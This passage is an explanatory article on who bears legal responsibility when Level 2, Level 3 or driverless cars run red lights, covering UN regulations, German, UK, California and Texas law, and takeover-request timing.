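At Level 3 the human may stop watching the road, so it makes little sense to blame that person for missing a red light. SAE's J3016 standard defines the level as "the sustained and ODD-specific performance by an ADS of the entire DDT", meaning that an automated driving system does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for. Under the definition, a user who is ready to take over should respond to the system's requests to do so and to evident vehicle failures. Responding to traffic lights is part of driving, so a Level 3 system designed for streets with signals has to do it. However, J3016 only classifies systems and creates no legal duty.

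UN Regulation 157 requires an active automated lane-keeping system to perform the whole driving task and comply with the traffic rules of the country it is in. Countries that apply the regulation use it to approve these systems, which drive the car within a lane at Level 3. It took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and a later amendment allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes. But it covers only roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, and such roads rarely have ordinary traffic lights.

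UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 driver assistance systems, so the driver remains responsible. It concentrates on helping the driver follow the traffic rules and on keeping the driver engaged, whereas Regulation 157 requires the software to follow the rules. Two cars could behave identically on the same road, but different parties could be responsible for a violation, depending on which regulation each car's system was approved under.

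#### Germany

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a highly automated system to be able to obey the traffic rules that apply to the driver. The person who switches the system on legally remains the driver. They may turn away from the traffic while it is on, but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when it issues a takeover request, or when circumstances make it obvious that the system can no longer be used as intended. The German government's explanation of the law gives other drivers honking as an example of such circumstances.

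If such a system ran a red light, the person in the seat would still legally be the driver. But a German fine for running a red light requires intent or negligence, and someone who was lawfully reading email was probably not negligent. If other drivers had been honking for several seconds, that person could be found negligent.

In Germany, an injured person's claim doesn't depend on who is responsible for the violation, because the car's registered keeper is liable even without being at fault. The keeper's compulsory insurance pays, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. For highly automated driving, the law raises the maximum liability for deaths and injuries from €5 million to €10 million.

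#### The United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in protecting the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the "user-in-charge". That person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself but remains responsible for other things, such as insurance. A company designated as the "authorised self-driving entity" answers to the regulator for how the car drives, and the regulator can fine it, order changes or withdraw the authorisation.

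To qualify, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The Act defines "legally" as driving "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so a car could qualify even if it occasionally ran a red light. Someone has to decide what rate is acceptable and how to measure it, and demonstrating a very low rate can take hundreds of thousands of approaches to red lights.

Under a 2018 law, if an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect. The government planned to start the full 2024 system in the second half of 2027, so the immunity has yet to be tested in court.

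#### Law without cases

The best-known Level 3 systems approved by the end of 2025 work on motorways or expressways, not on ordinary streets with traffic lights. They include Honda's in Japan, those from Mercedes-Benz and BMW in Germany, and the first two that China approved, in December 2025, from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand. There are therefore no cases applying the rules about red lights to these systems, and the first real test would come if one were approved for city streets.

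Some jurisdictions have not written special rules for the human at Level 3. California's vehicle code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat, if there is one. A police officer who saw a Level 3 car run a red light there could still treat that person as the operator.

#### A takeover request just before the light

A Level 3 system might issue a takeover request just as the car reaches a red light. If the request alone shifted responsibility to the human, a manufacturer could avoid blame by having the system issue one whenever its confidence was low.

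The existing rules mostly prevent the system from handing over control at the last moment. Under Regulation 157, the system must keep driving after it requests a takeover. If the human does not respond, it begins an emergency stop procedure no earlier than ten seconds after the request, unless a severe failure or imminent danger requires faster action. If the system can foresee an event, it must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before the event even if nobody responds.

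If a similar rule applied on a city street, a system that could not handle an upcoming signal would have to request a takeover at least 163 m before the stop line. At 50 km/h, the car covers 139 m in ten seconds and needs another 24 m to stop at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows for such a stop. A request 40 m before the line would leave the human about three seconds, and its lateness would itself be evidence against the manufacturer.

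German law also requires the system to give the driver enough time to take over. In the UK, the immunity continues after a takeover request until the set transition period ends. A person who ignores the request after that can become responsible for what the car does.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when the human responds quickly. If someone grabs the wheel one second before the line and the car then crosses on red, they were formally in control when the violation occurred. But nobody can stop a car in one second at 50 km/h, so a fair decision has to consider what the system did before the handover. Regulation 157 and German law require cars to record when control passes between the system and the human. These records would show the one-second gap, but courts or lawmakers would still have to decide how it affects responsibility.

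### Tickets for a car without a driver

When a driverless car runs a red light, there is no driver for a police officer to ticket. California addressed this with AB 1777, a law that took effect in July 2026. An officer who sees an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law while no human is driving can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice lists the alleged violation, the time and place, and the vehicle's license plate. The manufacturer must send it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars.

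The notice carries no automatic fine. It matters because the DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. For a large company, losing a permit is much worse than a fine of a few hundred dollars. But if the DMV files a notice without acting on it, the notice has almost no effect on the company.

Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law, so police can ticket a company much as they would a driver. This simplifies enforcement, but a fine meant to deter one person may have little effect on a company with thousands of cars. Traffic penalties for people also often rely on points, and a driver who collects enough of them loses their license. A fleet of 4,000 cars sharing one license could collect that many in a day, even if each car drove better than a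 careful human.

California's notices could build a record of violations by driving system, which ordinary tickets do poorly. NHTSA's reporting order covers only crashes, so a state record of red-light violations without collisions would help fill that gap. It would still miss every violation that no officer saw. Traffic cameras could find more, and where camera tickets go to the vehicle's owner, the lack of a driver makes no difference.

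A person injured by a driverless car sues the company that runs the service, the manufacturer or both. Nobody in the car can share the blame, but a remote worker might. If the worker wrongly approved a car's request to cross, the company would normally still pay, because employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work. Whether the worker also committed a traffic offence depends on whether approving a maneuver legally counts as driving.

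Without a driver, the defect question is also simpler, because a manufacturer can't argue that a supervising driver should have caught the error, and NHTSA's 2016 bulletin expressly covers fully automated vehicles. But there is no driver to prosecute, as there was in Aziz Riad's case, so prosecutors would need evidence against the company or particular people in it. The UK Act makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result.

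### Whether Level 2 makes drivers take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its maker.

Level 2 seems to fit this description when a waiting car sets off on red. The driver cannot predict the error, may get no warning and has about a second to prevent it. If police see the car cross, the driver gets a fine and perhaps a higher insurance premium, while the company can study the event and sell improved software. In Gardena, the driver was convicted of a crime and Tesla reached a confidential settlement.

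Marketing can make this more unfair. In December 2025 a California administrative judge found that the name "Full Self-Driving" was unambiguously false, according to Sina. The judge ordered Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state suspended for 30 days. The DMV dropped the suspension in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing and labeled FSD as supervised. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. Even that small a share would be 70,000 people among a million owners.

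Defenders of driver responsibility can fairly reply that nobody has to use a Level 2 system, and a driver who distrusts it at intersections can switch it off before each one. Other road users also need someone in the car with something to lose if it runs a red light. If drivers could escape a ticket by blaming the software, they would have less reason to watch it, and police at the roadside could not easily check the excuse. McGee also contributed to what happened by speeding up and looking away, and he had ignored many warnings on earlier trips.

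*Benavides* also shows that the driver doesn't necessarily bear all the blame. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and ordered it to pay far more than most drivers could. NHTSA can order a recall even if every driver involved was careless. But lawsuits and recalls are slow. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and NHTSA's investigation of FSD had not led to a recall by September 2026. Neither helps a driver ticketed for running a red light without hurting anyone, since no lawyer is likely to sue a carmaker over a fine of a few hundred dollars.

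The objection is therefore strongest for minor violations that the driver had no time to prevent, and weak for crashes like the one in Key Largo, where an attentive driver had about 11 seconds. A legislature could treat the two differently by letting a driver contest a ticket if the car's records showed that the system started from a standstill on red and that the driver braked within, say, two seconds. The violation would then go to the manufacturer, as it does for a driverless car in California. Drivers would still have to pay attention to qualify, and they would need access to the records, which the manufacturer usually holds.
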